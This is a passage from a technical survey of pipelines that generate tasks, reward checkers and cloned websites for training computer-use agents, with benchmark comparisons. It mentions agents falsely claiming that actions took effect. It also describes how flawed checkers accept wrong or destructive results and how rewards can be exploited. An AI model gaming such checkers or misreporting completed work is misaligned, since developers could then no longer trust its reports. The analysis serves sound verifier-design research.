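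OS-Genesis was tested on WebArena and on AndroidWorld, a set of 116 phone tasks that run in an emulator, with programs that check the results. The instruction-first column below shows the better of two baselines in which GPT-4o wrote tasks from opening screens and examples. One baseline used 1,000 trajectories and the other used 1,500, while OS-Genesis used 1,000.

| Model and test | Before training | Instruction-first | OS-Genesis |
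|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, AndroidWorld | 0.9% | 9.8% | 17.4% |
| InternVL2-8B, AndroidWorld | 2.2% | 5.4% | 17.0% |
| InternVL2-4B, AndroidWorld | 0.0% | 7.1% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, WebArena | 7.5% | 7.1% | 10.8% |
| InternVL2-8B, WebArena | 0.0% | 7.1% | 10.0% |
| InternVL2-4B, WebArena | 0.0% | 5.8% | 7.9% |

The advantage is large on phones and only two to four points on websites. The explorer also worked in the two benchmarks' environments, so these scores are weak evidence of performance on unfamiliar software. AndroidControl, which covers 833 apps, provides better evidence because the explorer had encountered only 20 of them. On its high-level tasks, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 44.5% with OS-Genesis data and 39.4% with the best instruction-first data.

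More surprisingly, agents trained on OS-Genesis data did better than agents trained on an equal amount of data from tasks written by people. For this comparison, GPT-4o carried out 500 tasks that people had written for the same apps. One explanation the researchers offer is that the human tasks sometimes didn't match what was in the apps at the time, a mismatch that exploration avoids. Data was better when people also performed the tasks, and agents trained on OS-Genesis data reached just over 80% of the success rate of agents trained on 1,000 human demonstrations.

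More trajectories helped, but the gains eventually levelled off. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to the limits of the trained models and partly to GPT-4o, which could not complete enough of the tasks it had written.

### Long tasks from short pieces

OS-Genesis trajectories average 6.4 steps, and one way to get longer ones is to chain short subtasks. *Scaling Synthetic Task Generation for Agents via Exploration* (Ramrakhya, Szot and colleagues, 2025) describes several pipelines that do this. A model proposes a small subtask for the current screen, an agent carries it out, and the model proposes the next one from the resulting screen. A model then summarises the chain as one instruction. *Explorer* (2025) collected 94,000 web trajectories this way, covering 49,000 URLs and 720,000 screenshots.

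*AgentSynth* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to the OSWorld desktop and uses it to control difficulty. A chain might consist of creating a workbook, formatting a column as euros, drawing a chart and pasting the chart into a letter. The agent under test sees only "Prepare a letter with a chart of the sales in euros", and has to work out and complete all the steps. The generator has a much easier job because it attempts one subtask at a time, each of at most ten steps, and a model judge checks each one. If the generator finishes only part of a subtask, another model rewrites the subtask to describe that part.

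Each trajectory cost about $0.60. The generator obtained a full demonstration for 65% of tasks with one subtask and 52% of tasks with six. GPT-5.1, working within a framework that plans and checks its own steps, solved 62% of the one-subtask tasks and 14% of the six-subtask tasks. When the same generator wrote long tasks all at once, it could demonstrate only 11% of the hardest group, and GPT-5.1 solved 48% of those that remained. A pipeline that keeps only the tasks it can demonstrate therefore discards most of the hard ones, and chaining subtasks avoids this.

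Much of the added difficulty comes from the tasks being longer. An agent with an independent 62% chance of completing each subtask would finish three in a row 24% of the time and six in a row 6% of the time. GPT-5.1 did so 20% and 14% of the time, respectively.

Human reviewers judged 91% of a set of 100 AgentSynth tasks feasible and realistic. The other 9% had a defect, although an agent had supposedly carried out every subtask. A label can stop matching the recording when a subtask is revised or when the final summary is written.

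*SEE* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds long tasks from transitions it has already recorded, without performing them again. The system explores a phone app and builds a graph whose nodes are screens and the elements on them, and whose edges between screens are actions. After each action, it checks that the result fits what the button appeared to be for, and adds the transition to the graph only if it does. To create a task, the system samples several screens, and a language model orders them into a list of subgoals and writes an overall instruction. A standard search algorithm then finds a path from each screen to the next. The resulting trajectories average 14.8 steps. Extra trajectories take little compute because no model has to interpret the screenshots again.

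Fan and colleagues report that agents fine-tuned on this data also improved on unseen screens. But the system confirms each transition separately, and a route made of confirmed transitions can still fail. It recognises a screen by stable regions such as the top and bottom bars. A shopping basket with items in it and an empty one could therefore count as the same screen, even though the checkout button doesn't work when the basket is empty.

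### Feasible tasks can be poor practice

Ramrakhya and colleagues use exploration more loosely in their system, AutoPlay. An explorer goes through an app many times, each time with summaries of its earlier visits so that it looks for something new. A task generator then reads a recording as background information, along with a guideline such as "write tasks that create, edit or delete items seen in the recording". One visit to a calendar can lead to several tasks about the events and people found there.

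Nobody has performed these tasks yet, so some turn out to be impossible or too hard. An agent built on GPT-4o completed about 8,000 of 20,000 phone tasks, as judged by another model, and about 3,500 of 10,000 desktop tasks. Training on the successes raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 19.5% to 40.1% on AndroidWorld and from 3.7% to 11.4% on OSWorld. AutoPlay had explored the same 20 apps that AndroidWorld uses.

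Ramrakhya and colleagues also compared four methods of writing 5,000 phone tasks. One of these methods, chaining, is their own version of the approach in *Explorer* and AgentSynth.

| Source of the tasks | Tasks completed by the demonstrating agent | Trained agent on AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|
| App descriptions and opening screens | 21.3% | 28.8% |
| Chained subtasks, labelled afterwards | 56.4% | 21.6% |
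| AutoPlay without guidelines | 43.5% | 26.7% |
| AutoPlay | 46.0% | 38.2% |

The chained tasks were the easiest to complete, but the agent trained on them was the weakest, only about two points better than the model before training. Training on tasks written without exploration worked better, although the demonstrating agent completed less than half as many of them. Ramrakhya and colleagues explain that chaining easy subgoals produces easy tasks that resemble one another. A competitor's version of a method may understate how well it works, but the gap between AutoPlay and the chained tasks is 16.6 points. Whether tasks can be completed seems to matter less for training than how much of the app they cover.

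### Testing a label by replaying it

Shao, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *HATS* that over 70% of the traces from random exploration come down to trivial actions such as opening a menu. They instead direct the search towards ambiguous interactions, such as a plus icon that does different things on different pages or a button that works only after some earlier step. Labels for these interactions are also the most likely to leave out something essential, so HATS tests every label.

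From each recording, a model selects a meaningful sequence of actions A and writes an instruction for it. An agent then follows the instruction from the same starting point and produces a sequence B. The match between them is

R = (actions in A that have an equivalent in B) / (all actions in A)

If R is below 0.7, a model adds missing context to the instruction and the agent tries again. If the match stays poor, HATS discards the task. Otherwise, HATS stores the instruction with replay B, which the agent produced by following that instruction.

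A tree search uses the same match score, R, to decide where to explore next. Each task earns a reward of 1/(R + 0.01), which is about 1 for a perfect match and about 3.8 for a match of 0.25, so the search returns to parts of the app where instructions are hard to replay.

First-draft instructions had an average match of 0.26. Three rounds of repair raised the average match to 0.40 and the trained agent's success rate on part of AndroidWorld from 16.0% to 23.1%. The low match scores overstate the labelling errors, since a replay can also fail because the agent makes mistakes, or differ because it found another valid route. For the same reason, the search may favour places where the replaying agent performs poorly rather than where the labels are wrong.

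Shao and colleagues report that, with Qwen2-VL-7B, HATS scored 24.4% on all of AndroidWorld and OS-Genesis scored 11.5%. Sun and colleagues had reported 17.4% for OS-Genesis with the same model. Scores for an untrained GPT-4o agent also differ between the two papers, at 45.2% in one and 23.7% in the other. HATS's lead over OS-Genesis is believable, but its size is uncertain because the test conditions differed so much.

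### The explorer's habits

Backward derivation can't produce a task about something the explorer never did. When BAGEL explored a flight-booking page, no single demonstration was wrong, but all of them were for flights in December, while the test used dates spread over the year.

Some gaps are deliberate. On live websites, NNetNav's explorer is not allowed to log in or submit content, and AgentSynth rules out tasks that need a login or send an email. These precautions are sensible, but they leave agents without practice in a large part of what people do online. Other gaps follow from the design of the explorer. The program in OS-Genesis clicks, types and scrolls, so it won't find anything that requires dragging. SEE ranks buttons partly by position and favours the top and bottom bars.

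Keeping only successful attempts narrows the selection further, as it does in UI-Mate. AutoPlay's demonstrating agent had trouble with date wheels, fine text editing and moving between apps, and the agent trained on its successes had the same weaknesses. On the desktop, AutoPlay generated few tasks that involved several applications, shell scripts or web searches. Ramrakhya and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in their guidelines.

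Guidelines have the clearest effect of these remedies, a gain of 11.5 points in the comparison above. But they bring back a person's idea of which tasks matter, which exploration was meant to replace. NNetNav and AgentSynth instead give the model a different persona for each session so that it looks for different things.

Sun and colleagues found that human demonstrators wrote varied instructions but carried them out with a narrow set of familiar actions, while the OS-Genesis data was varied in both. They measured variety by using a language model to convert instructions and actions into vectors, then calculating how far apart the vectors were.

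### What a recording lacks as a checker

Imitation learning needs only a recording and an accurate label for it. Reinforcement learning also needs a way to judge each new attempt, which may reach the same result through different actions. An agent that formats column D with the toolbar's currency button shares almost no clicks with the recording, so comparing clicks would reject a correct attempt. Comparing final states is better but still too strict if every detail has to match. It would reject the German euro format, and it might require a second window that the explorer happened to leave open.

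To build a reusable state checker, developers need access to the files or databases behind the screen and a snapshot of the initial state that they can restore before every attempt. A person or model must then separate the recorded changes that the instruction requires from incidental ones, and decide what must stay unchanged. A program can check for the result, but developers need to test it on routes the explorer didn't take. The recorded end state can serve as the reference state if the label describes it accurately. If the label claims more than the explorer achieved, a correct checker will reject that state, which exposes the mistake.

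AutoPlay avoids this work by using a model judge, but the judge's errors enter the reward. With Qwen2.5-VL-32B as judge, reinforcement learning raised a 3-billion-parameter agent's score on AndroidWorld from 34.2% to 39.9%. The share of tasks it solved at least once in five tries rose only from 52.2% to 53.4%, so the agent mainly became more reliable at tasks it could already do. For stability, the training used only the roughly 8,000 tasks that the demonstrating agent had completed, which again left out the hardest ones. OS-Helix, a pipeline that also explores before it proposes tasks, instead writes a separate checker for each task.

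## How does a model write a program that checks the result?

A state checker has to judge finished states that nobody has seen yet, but a pipeline can test it only on states that it already has. The usual minimum test uses two of them. If E₀ is the initial state, E* the reference state and R the checker, the pipeline keeps R only if

R(E₀) = 0 and R(E*) = 1

If the first equation fails, an agent can earn a reward without doing anything. If the second fails, either the checker is too strict or the generator built the wrong reference state.

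Almost any difference between the two states satisfies this condition, so both of the bad euro checkers described earlier would pass. A model can write many more like them, and pipelines differ mainly in how they try to prevent such checkers.

### When one model does everything

In *EvoCUA* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a single vision-language model writes the instruction, the correct output files and the checker. The pipeline immediately runs the code in a virtual machine and returns the output files or error messages to the model, which revises its work until the code runs and passes quality checks. A shared library holds the tests that many tasks need.

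Running the code exposes crashes and misused functions, but it is much less likely to expose a misunderstanding. CUA-Gym avoids using one model to build the reference state and write the checker, because that model's checker tends to test how the reference state was built instead of whether the task was completed. Suppose a model has just written a script that gives every cell in column D the format `[$€-2] #,##0.00`. The script is still in its context when it writes the checker, and the easiest way to accept the reference state is to look for that exact format code. The resulting checker is too strict and fails an agent that chooses the German euro format.

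A misreading of the instruction would also affect both scripts. If the model treats "format as euros" as an instruction to convert the amounts, it multiplies them by an exchange rate in the reference state and then tests for the multiplied amounts. Both equations hold, but the checker fails every agent that does the task correctly.

Xue and colleagues look for such faults after the task is built. A computer-use agent attempts each task, and both the checker and a separate reward model score the attempts. When the two pass rates differ widely, people inspect a sample of the tasks, and the team changes the pipeline if the checker is clearly at fault. The team also removes tasks whose instructions, startup settings or success conditions overlap with those of existing benchmarks.

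This process produced tens of thousands of tasks, and the 32-billion-parameter agent trained with them scored 56.7% on OSWorld-Verified. Xue and colleagues write that executable checkers eliminate the ambiguity of rewards expressed in natural language. However, a program gives the same result every time it checks the same file, even when that result is wrong.

### How CUA-Gym divides the work

CUA-Gym starts from an instruction and a description of the files, entities and application states that the task requires. For each application, a model builds a tree of features from documentation and web research, and the instructions come from this tree. The tree for the spreadsheet program LibreOffice Calc has 147 end points, one of which lists an instruction almost identical to the euro task. To limit repetition, the pipeline rejects an instruction that shares more than half of its four-word sequences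 with an earlier one, and allows each sentence template at most three times per application.

Three agents then build the rest of the task. The Orchestrator starts two virtual machines and manages the other two agents. The Generator writes one script that produces the initial state on the first machine and another that produces the reference state on the second. The Discriminator writes the checker, which divides the task into smaller requirements and adds up partial credit into a score between 0 and 1.

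The Generator and the Discriminator run as separate processes with separate folders, and the Discriminator cannot open the Generator's scripts. It has to work out from the instruction what a finished task looks like. If the Generator converts the amounts in column D and the Discriminator expects the original amounts, the checker rejects the reference state, which exposes the misunderstanding.

The paper is inconsistent about how much the Discriminator can see. In the abstract and the pseudocode, it works from the task description without seeing the states, but the main text and a table of access rights also give it read-only access to both machines. That access could still let it copy an incidental detail, such as the exact euro code in the reference workbook. The Discriminator can't see the particular script that creates the reference state, but both agents read the same guide to each application,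 which contains templates for such scripts as well as for checkers.

The Orchestrator accepts a task only when five conditions hold.

1. The script for the initial state runs without an error.
2. The script for the reference state runs without an error.
3. The checker returns 1.0 for the reference state.
4. The checker returns 0.0 for the initial state.
5. The checker's code contains none of six forbidden patterns.

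The fifth condition is meant to catch checkers that verify nothing. An automatic scan looks for success flags that the code sets to true without computing anything, constants that stand in for a test, and functions that return 0.5 or 1.0 without inspecting the environment. It also rejects credit given just because a file exists, calls to outside programs, and comments describing checks that no code performs. A checker that only compares the workbook's modification time with an earlier one could still pass the scan, because it does perform a computation.

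If a condition fails, the Discriminator writes a review with the two scores and a recommendation, and the Generator revises its scripts. After five unsuccessful rounds the pipeline discards the task. Wang and colleagues found that most tasks still failing at that point had ambiguous or impossible instructions, which further rounds would not fix.

The Generator and the Discriminator both work towards agreement, although the arrangement is called adversarial. Neither agent tries to build a wrong finished state that the checker would accept. The Generator may even change a correct reference state to satisfy a checker that is too strict, because the Discriminator's review is the only feedback it receives.

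### Filtering the finished tasks

About 36,500 tasks came through this loop, and two further filters removed 12% of them. In the first, language models from several families check each task for inconsistencies, unclear instructions and ways to cheat, then vote on whether to keep it. This vote rejected about 3,100 tasks. If most of the models recommend a clearer instruction, the pipeline adopts the rewrite from the most confident model. That can fix an ambiguous request, but the checker was written to fit the old instruction.

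The second filter has Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempt each remaining task several times. The checker scores every attempt, and so does a model judge that is given the final screenshot and a list of criteria. The judge can detect faults the checker doesn't test for, such as a chart without axis labels. If their average scores differ by more than a set margin, the pipeline returns the task to the Discriminator. It drops the task if the scores still differ by more than that margin after two revisions.

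The pipeline also removes a task if both scores are zero on every attempt, since it is probably impossible, and keeps fewer of the tasks that Claude solves at once. This stage rejected 1,278 tasks, leaving 32,112. Unlike the two prepared states, the attempts provide a sample of states that an agent really leaves behind. But they come from one capable model, so a wrong checker can pass this stage if Claude doesn't make the mistake that the checker would accept. A wrong checker can also pass if the mistake isn't visible in the last screenshot.

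### What agents gained from the tasks

Wang and colleagues trained two open models from the Qwen3.5 family on 10,858 of these tasks. They first trained both models to imitate Claude's successful trajectories, then used reinforcement learning with 16 attempts per task.

| Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | OSWorld-Verified | 54.5% | 62.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | OSWorld-Verified | 62.2% | 72.6% |
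| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | WebArena | 40.8% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | WebArena | 54.0% | 56.0% |

After imitation alone, the smaller model scored about 53% on OSWorld-Verified, slightly below its starting score. Its later improvement on that test therefore came from reinforcement learning with the generated checkers.

The gains on WebArena are smaller. Two percentage points are about 16 of its 812 tasks. WebArena is the more independent test because its websites were not used in training. However, the 94 imitation web applications that Wang and colleagues generated for CUA-Gym include versions of GitLab and Reddit, which resemble two of the WebArena sites.

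A second experiment trained the smaller model on sets of about 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 tasks, with the same starting point and settings each time. The largest set produced the highest score on OSWorld-Verified, and the score showed no sign of levelling off. With the two smaller sets, scores levelled off closer to their initial values.

Scores rose in all three runs without the sudden collapses that exploitable rewards can cause, and Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the checkers are sound. The rise is reasonable evidence against widespread cheating, because people wrote the OSWorld checkers, and an agent that had only learned to fool the generated ones would be unlikely to improve on OSWorld. But scores could still rise if a minority of the generated checkers were faulty. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the barrier, because all three training sets came from the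 same pipeline.

The largest runs also used only one random seed each. A full run took about five days on 192 graphics processors for the smaller model and 512 for the larger one, so repeating runs would have taken a lot of computing time. Wang and colleagues therefore present the results as evidence that more verified tasks help, and don't claim to have measured how far the method can go.

### Fixing the success conditions first

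*OS-HELIX* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) separates the roles at a different point, between defining success and writing the checker. An Exploration Agent looks around a prepared desktop, where it may open things, click and scroll but not make destructive changes. It then proposes an instruction and a list of observable success conditions. Once the pipeline accepts the proposal, it freezes the instruction and conditions and passes them to a separate Evaluator Agent, which writes the checker.

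For the euro task, the conditions might be that the amounts in column D are unchanged, that they appear in euros with two decimals, and that the file is saved. The Evaluator Agent can't drop a condition just because it is awkward to test. Freezing the conditions also keeps the instruction and the checker aligned, whereas in CUA-Gym the vote can lead to an instruction being rewritten late in the process. But if the list omits a condition, the checker will omit it too.

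Yang and colleagues require a checker to compile and to score the initial state as 0. A program that always returns 0 would meet both requirements, so a later step has to show that success is possible. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempts the tasks, and a checker that passes one of its trajectories provides that evidence. During reinforcement learning, the pipeline gives the agent less practice on tasks it hardly ever succeeds at, which would include any task whose checker rejects everything.

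Claude Sonnet 4.6 serves as the Exploration Agent, the Evaluator Agent and the demonstrator, so these roles are only partly separate. It also judges its own trajectories when a task needs a visual check. Separate conversations prevent it from copying its earlier work, but it may well misread an instruction the same way each time. GPT-5.5 independently reviews quality, and reinforcement learning uses only tasks that a program can check without a visual judge.

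The agents trained on this data can run Python and shell commands as well as use the screen. The 27-billion-parameter version scored 46.5% on OSWorld-Verified before this training, 62.75% after imitation and 66.44% after reinforcement learning. Without any data from the nine application domains in the test, it still scored 62.31% after imitation, so most of the gain did not depend on practising with the same programs.

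In CUA-Gym, by contrast, imitation produced no gain on this test, but the two papers are hard to compare. For the same untrained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B model on OSWorld-Verified, Yang and colleagues measured 39.2% with screen actions alone, while Wang and colleagues list 54.5%. One likely reason is that Yang's team allowed 50 steps and Wang's allowed 100. A low starting score leaves more room for improvement, so the sizes of the gains are weak evidence of which pipeline writes better checkers.

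### Reusable inspection tools

CUA-Gym and OS-Helix write a new checker for every task. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) first builds a set of inspection tools for each application, which many tasks can share. An agent lists the parts of the application's state that a program can read, then writes commands, called endpoints, that return them as structured data. For a spreadsheet, an endpoint might use LibreOffice's programming interface or read the saved file. For a browser, it might use the debugging protocol or a database in the user's profile.

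The set covers 33 desktop applications with an average of 17.7 endpoints each. Before any task depends on an endpoint, the agent tests it against the running application, with cases that should pass, cases that should fail and common errors such as a missing file. It repairs the endpoint until the tests succeed, and later calibration runs check for remaining faults. This tests each endpoint more thoroughly than checking it against two states would. But because tasks share endpoints, an undetected fault in one affects every task that uses it.

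The pipeline withholds the list of endpoints from the model that proposes tasks, since the model might otherwise propose only tasks that are already easy to check. If a proposed result can be read from the application but no endpoint reports it yet, the pipeline adds one. Wei and colleagues excluded 17 tasks because a program couldn't reliably check all of their conditions. In a diagram editor, for example, a program can confirm that an arrow exists but may not be able to tell whether it visibly connects the right two boxes. Excluding such tasks creates a bias against those whose result is mainly visual, which good endpoints can't remove.

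The 1,000 finished tasks have an average of 6.9 checks each. In one task, the agent has to calculate sales commissions at 5%, 8% or 10%, depending on the amount sold. The checks test whether the first cell contains an IF formula and whether the formulas give the right values for sales in all three bands. An agent that writes a plausible formula with the wrong threshold can therefore lose credit.

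The reward is the fraction of checks passed, which can conflict with the requirement that the initial state score zero. In a task about arranging a piano piece for four instruments, one check confirms that the original file still exists and another that the musical score still has four measures in 4/4 time. Both checks pass before the agent does anything, so an agent that stops immediately gets partial credit.

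Checks of this kind are useful because they detect damage, but a checker that awards separate points for them cannot satisfy R(E₀) = 0. To keep them, the checker has to treat them as preconditions, which add nothing to the score when they hold and reduce it to zero when they don't. A model required to meet the two-state condition can therefore easily leave these checks out.

### A checker for the euro task

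Here is a short checker for a workbook with amounts in cells D2 to D900.

```
open the saved workbook; if it does not open, return 0
for each cell from D2 to D900:
    if the value is not a number, return 0
    if the format code does not contain "€", return 0
    if the format code does not contain "#,##0.00", return 0
return 1
```

The checker looks reasonable. It reads the file on disk, goes through every row and accepts both euro formats discussed earlier. It also meets the two-state condition, as the first two rows of the table show.

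| State of column D | Verdict | Is the verdict right? |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state, plain numbers | 0 | Yes |
| Reference state, 1234.5 shown as €1,234.50 | 1 | Yes |
| German format, 1234.5 shown as 1,234.50 € | 1 | Yes |
| Amounts retyped as text | 0 | Yes |
| Amounts multiplied by 0.9, then formatted | 1 | No, false acceptance |
| Three decimals, 1234.5 shown as €1,234.500 | 1 | No, false acceptance |
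| Format code `[$€-2] #,###.00`, 1234.5 shown as €1,234.50 | 0 | No, false rejection |

In the fifth row, the agent has changed every amount in the workbook, and 1234.5 has become 1111.05. The checker accepts this because it tests only whether the cells contain numbers, not whether the numbers are unchanged. The three-decimal format passes because its code, `#,##0.000`, contains the shorter code that the checker looks for.

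Comparing column D with a copy of the original amounts would fix the first of these gaps. But the original and repaired checkers both return 0 for the initial state and 1 for the reference state, so the two-state condition cannot show which is better. An agent could also erase the contents of column B and pass either version.

A checker that Wang and colleagues print in full has a similar gap. Its task is to pad employee numbers with zeros to five digits using the TEXT function, so that 42 becomes 00042. The checker tests whether each formula begins with `=TEXT(`, contains `00000` and refers to the right cell. An agent that pads the numbers to six digits writes `000000`, which contains `00000`, and gets the full score of 1.0. The formula `=TEXT(A2,REPT("0",5))` gives the correct result, but an agent that uses it throughout gets only 0.3.

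The checker could avoid both errors by reading the resulting employee numbers instead of the formulas, but the way the reference state was built makes this difficult. A script wrote the workbook with a Python library that stores formulas without calculating them, so the file contains no results until a spreadsheet program opens and saves it. A checker that used the same library to look for 00042 would reject the reference state. This may be why the checker tests the text of the formulas. If so, the second equation pushed the checker towards testing the construction, despite the barrier.

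The same checker sends Ctrl+S to the spreadsheet program before it reads the file. This is sensible for a task that doesn't mention saving, because it prevents the checker from rejecting work that an agent finished but didn't save. In the euro task, it would make the instruction "and save the file" impossible to check.

### What two states can prove

A correct pass-or-fail checker returns 1 for every final state that satisfies the instruction and 0 for every other state. The two-state condition tests one state that doesn't satisfy the instruction and one that the generator believes does. Passing shows that the checker runs, finds the files it needs and doesn't return the same verdict for every state. If separate agents made the checker and the reference state, passing is also some evidence that they understood the instruction the same way.

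It doesn't show that the reference state belongs to G. One of the CUA-Gym examples asks the agent to turn a PDF of expenses into a workbook named `global_expenses.xlsx`, but the script that creates the reference state saves it as `l3_pcb1_040.xlsx`, after the task's internal number. A checker must accept `l3_pcb1_040.xlsx` to pass the reference state. If it doesn't also accept `global_expenses.xlsx`, it rejects an agent that follows the instruction.

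The same example shows that a checker's description can be stricter than its code. Column I should multiply each local amount by its exchange rate, and the description says the checker tests for formulas of the form `=D*F`. The code accepts any formula that contains an equals sign and an asterisk, so `=D2*D2` would pass, and a reviewer who reads only the description would not notice.

A script can also produce a reference state that no one would reach through the interface. According to CUA-Gym's guide to LibreOffice Calc, the Python library can define a filter without hiding any rows, and the rows are hidden only when the spreadsheet program opens the file. A checker that accepts the scripted workbook may still misjudge one that an agent filtered through the interface. Attempts by a real agent are better test cases here, because they end in states that the software itself has saved.

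More test states can expose more of these errors, but they don't help catch an attempt that reaches the correct final state destructively, such as by clearing column D and retyping all 899 amounts. A checker that reads only the final state must pass that attempt, even though one typing mistake would have damaged the data.

Detecting this requires a record of the actions or the states in between. OpenComputer records every action and screenshot but calculates its reward from the final state alone. In CUA-Gym, even the model judge that provides the second score uses only the final screenshot. CUA-Gym's reinforcement learning also favoured attempts that finished within the step limit, and the agents learned to combine several actions in one step, which shortened their trajectories by 33% to 45%. Most of these combinations were harmless, such as typing a value and pressing Enter. But this kind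 of reward encourages an agent to take a destructive route when it is shorter than a careful one.

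## What is gained by generating the application too?

A state checker has to read the files or database behind the screen, and on a live website only the owner can do that. When an agent presses "Book" on a travel site, the agent's developers see a confirmation page but can't look up whether the booking exists, so they have to let a model judge decide from the screenshots. In *Echoverse*, a Microsoft Research report from July 2026, Pandya, Gupta and colleagues write that such judges typically err by believing an agent's confident claim to have completed an action that never took effect.

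Developers also can't reset a live site between attempts. Much of the work people want to hand over requires a login, and every attempt changes a real account, sends a real message or spends real money. Many sites also slow down or block automated visitors. On WebVoyager's live websites, Pandya and colleagues' starting model scored 66.5% through a hosted browser service that avoids most blocks, but 50.9% from an ordinary data centre.

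If a coding agent writes the application, the developers control its database, and an order placed by mistake harms nobody. However, the agent being trained then practises on an imitation of a real application.

### Cloning a website with its database

*Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026) presents VeriEnv, which copies existing websites. A coding agent based on GPT-5.2 receives screenshots of the real site and writes the application code, a database filled with generated records, and a Python interface that lets other programs query the data. The agent then operates the new site through Playwright, a tool for controlling a browser from code, and fixes whatever doesn't work.

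Next, a language model writes about fifty tasks for the site, each with a short validation program. On a clone of an apartment-rental site, one task asks for the name and minimum monthly price of the cheapest listing in Columbus, Ohio. The validation program searches for Columbus through the Python interface, sorts the results by price and returns the first. If the program works, the information exists and the task should be possible. The result also supplies the expected answer, and the checker tests whether the agent's reply includes "Reed-Hill Apartments". For other tasks, the program tests conditions on the final state of the database. The agent never has access to the Python interface, because it could look up the answer there.

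This method produces an expected answer before any agent has solved the task. But the validation program accesses the data differently from the agent, so their answers can differ. If the web page sorted prices as text, it would put $1,050 before $900, while the interface used by the validation program might sort them correctly. An agent that correctly followed the instruction to read the first listing would then fail. Stored answers can also become outdated when a reset refills the database with different random data, which was the most common fault found in a human audit of the checkers.

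Chae and colleagues report 149 cloned sites and 7,400 tasks. Cloning a site took 83.5 minutes and cost $3.60 on average, including debugging and task generation, which works out to about seven cents per task. In an analysis of 136 sites, the coding agent failed on 39, most often because the server had no startup script or because task generation broke down. The remaining 97 were used for training.

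Two small models attempted the generated tasks and then learned to imitate their own successful attempts. The table includes Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on more than 100 live websites. Chae and colleagues left out 80 of these tasks because the sites blocked agents.

| Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | WebArena-Lite | 7.9% | 13.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | WebArena-Lite | 3.0% | 12.7% |
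| Qwen3-4B | Online-Mind2Web | 13.2% | 20.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Online-Mind2Web | 11.4% | 24.5% |

In the text, Chae and colleagues report gains of 6.06 and 9.09 points on WebArena-Lite, although Llama's listed scores differ by 9.70. The two models completed 10 and 16 more of the 165 tasks than before. Chae and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to the successful attempts, which show the model how to structure its reasoning and actions. For a model that starts at 3%, learning to give valid commands could account for a good part of the gain.

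In another experiment, they cloned sites from WebArena and trained a separate agent for each site, using only its clone. The original sites stood in for real services that an agent must not touch during training. Performance rose from one round to the next, and the gains were larger and steadier than with PAE, which has a model propose tasks for existing sites and judge the results. The advantage was clearest for the shop and the content management system. This is the most practical use of cloning, because a company could train an agent for its own service without giving it access to customers' accounts. However, the two methods differ in the site, the tasks and the checker, so the comparison can't show which of these caused the advantage.

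### A website as a finite state machine

VeriEnv's coding agent writes the site's logic as it sees fit, so nobody has a list of the states that the site can reach. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *AutoWebWorld*, specify the states first. They define each site as a finite state machine, which consists of a set of states and rules for moving between them, and then have a coding agent build pages to match. A state is a pair

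s = (p, σ)

where p is the current page and σ holds the values that matter on that page, such as the search text or the contents of a cart. Each action has a precondition and an effect. If the precondition isn't met, the simplest rule is that nothing changes.

Suppose a shop sells one mug, in red or blue, and the cart holds at most one item. The site needs only four rules.

| Action | Precondition | Effect |
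|---|---|---|
| Choose a colour | On the product page | That colour is selected |
| Add to cart | On the product page, with a colour selected and the cart empty | The cart holds a mug of that colour |
| Open cart | On the product page | The cart page opens with the same contents |
| Check out | On the cart page, with a mug in the cart | The confirmation page shows the order |

A breadth-first search finds every state the agent can reach with one action, then every new state it can reach with two, and so on.

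| Actions needed | New states |
|---|---|
| 0 | Product page, no colour selected, empty cart |
| 1 | Product page with red selected; product page with blue selected; empty cart page |
| 2 | Product page with red selected and a red mug in the cart; the same with blue |
| 3 | Cart page with a red mug; cart page with a blue mug; two product-page states in which the selected colour differs from the mug in the cart |
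| 4 | Confirmation of a red mug; confirmation of a blue mug |

The shop has twelve reachable states. The task "Order a blue mug" corresponds to the target state (confirmation page, blue mug), and the search has already found a shortest solution, which is to choose blue, add the mug, open the cart and check out. The checker compares the agent's final state with the target. It rejects an agent that ordered a red mug but accepts one that first selected red and then changed to blue, because that route also ends in the target state.

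The checker rejects the red mug only because it compares the order as well as the page. The simplest success criterion that Wu and colleagues describe, reaching one of a list of final pages, would accept the red mug too.

In the full pipeline, GPT-5.1 writes the state machine from a theme and the name of a reference site, and other GPT-5.1 agents check and revise it. Gemini 3 Pro builds the pages. A script then replays every path in the finished site and discards those that fail. DeepSeek-V3.2 writes the instruction last, so this is a form of backward derivation with a search algorithm in place of the exploring agent. The replay shows that a path works, but it runs before the instruction is written, so it could not detect the missing colour if DeepSeek wrote "Order a mug" for the blue-mug path.

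The approach also limits how complicated a site can be. A page with ten variables of three values each has 59,049 possible combinations, and a real shop has far more variables. The 29 sites that Wu and colleagues built have about 30 pages each and run on mock data. They yielded 11,663 paths averaging 21.9 steps, at a cost of about four cents per path. Most of the money was spent on generating written reasoning for each step.

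Wu and colleagues trained on about 16,000 examples, made up of one path per task and exercises in locating elements on the screen. The training rewarded each step separately, with part of the reward for clicking in the right place. They tested the agents on the nine WebVoyager sites that blocked them least, with at most 15 actions per task. Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 5.6% to 27.4%, just above UI-TARS-1.5-7B at 26.5%.

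Training on only 256 examples produced more than half of that rise, bringing the score to 17.6%. So few examples can't teach a model much about how websites work, so it was probably learning to respond in the required format. Gemini 3 Pro, a far more capable model, scored 5.5% in the same test, which also suggests that models could score poorly in this set-up for reasons other than weak web skills. The later rise from 19.1% with 1,024 examples to 27.4% with the full set is better evidence that the model learned something useful from the generated sites.

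### One application for each task

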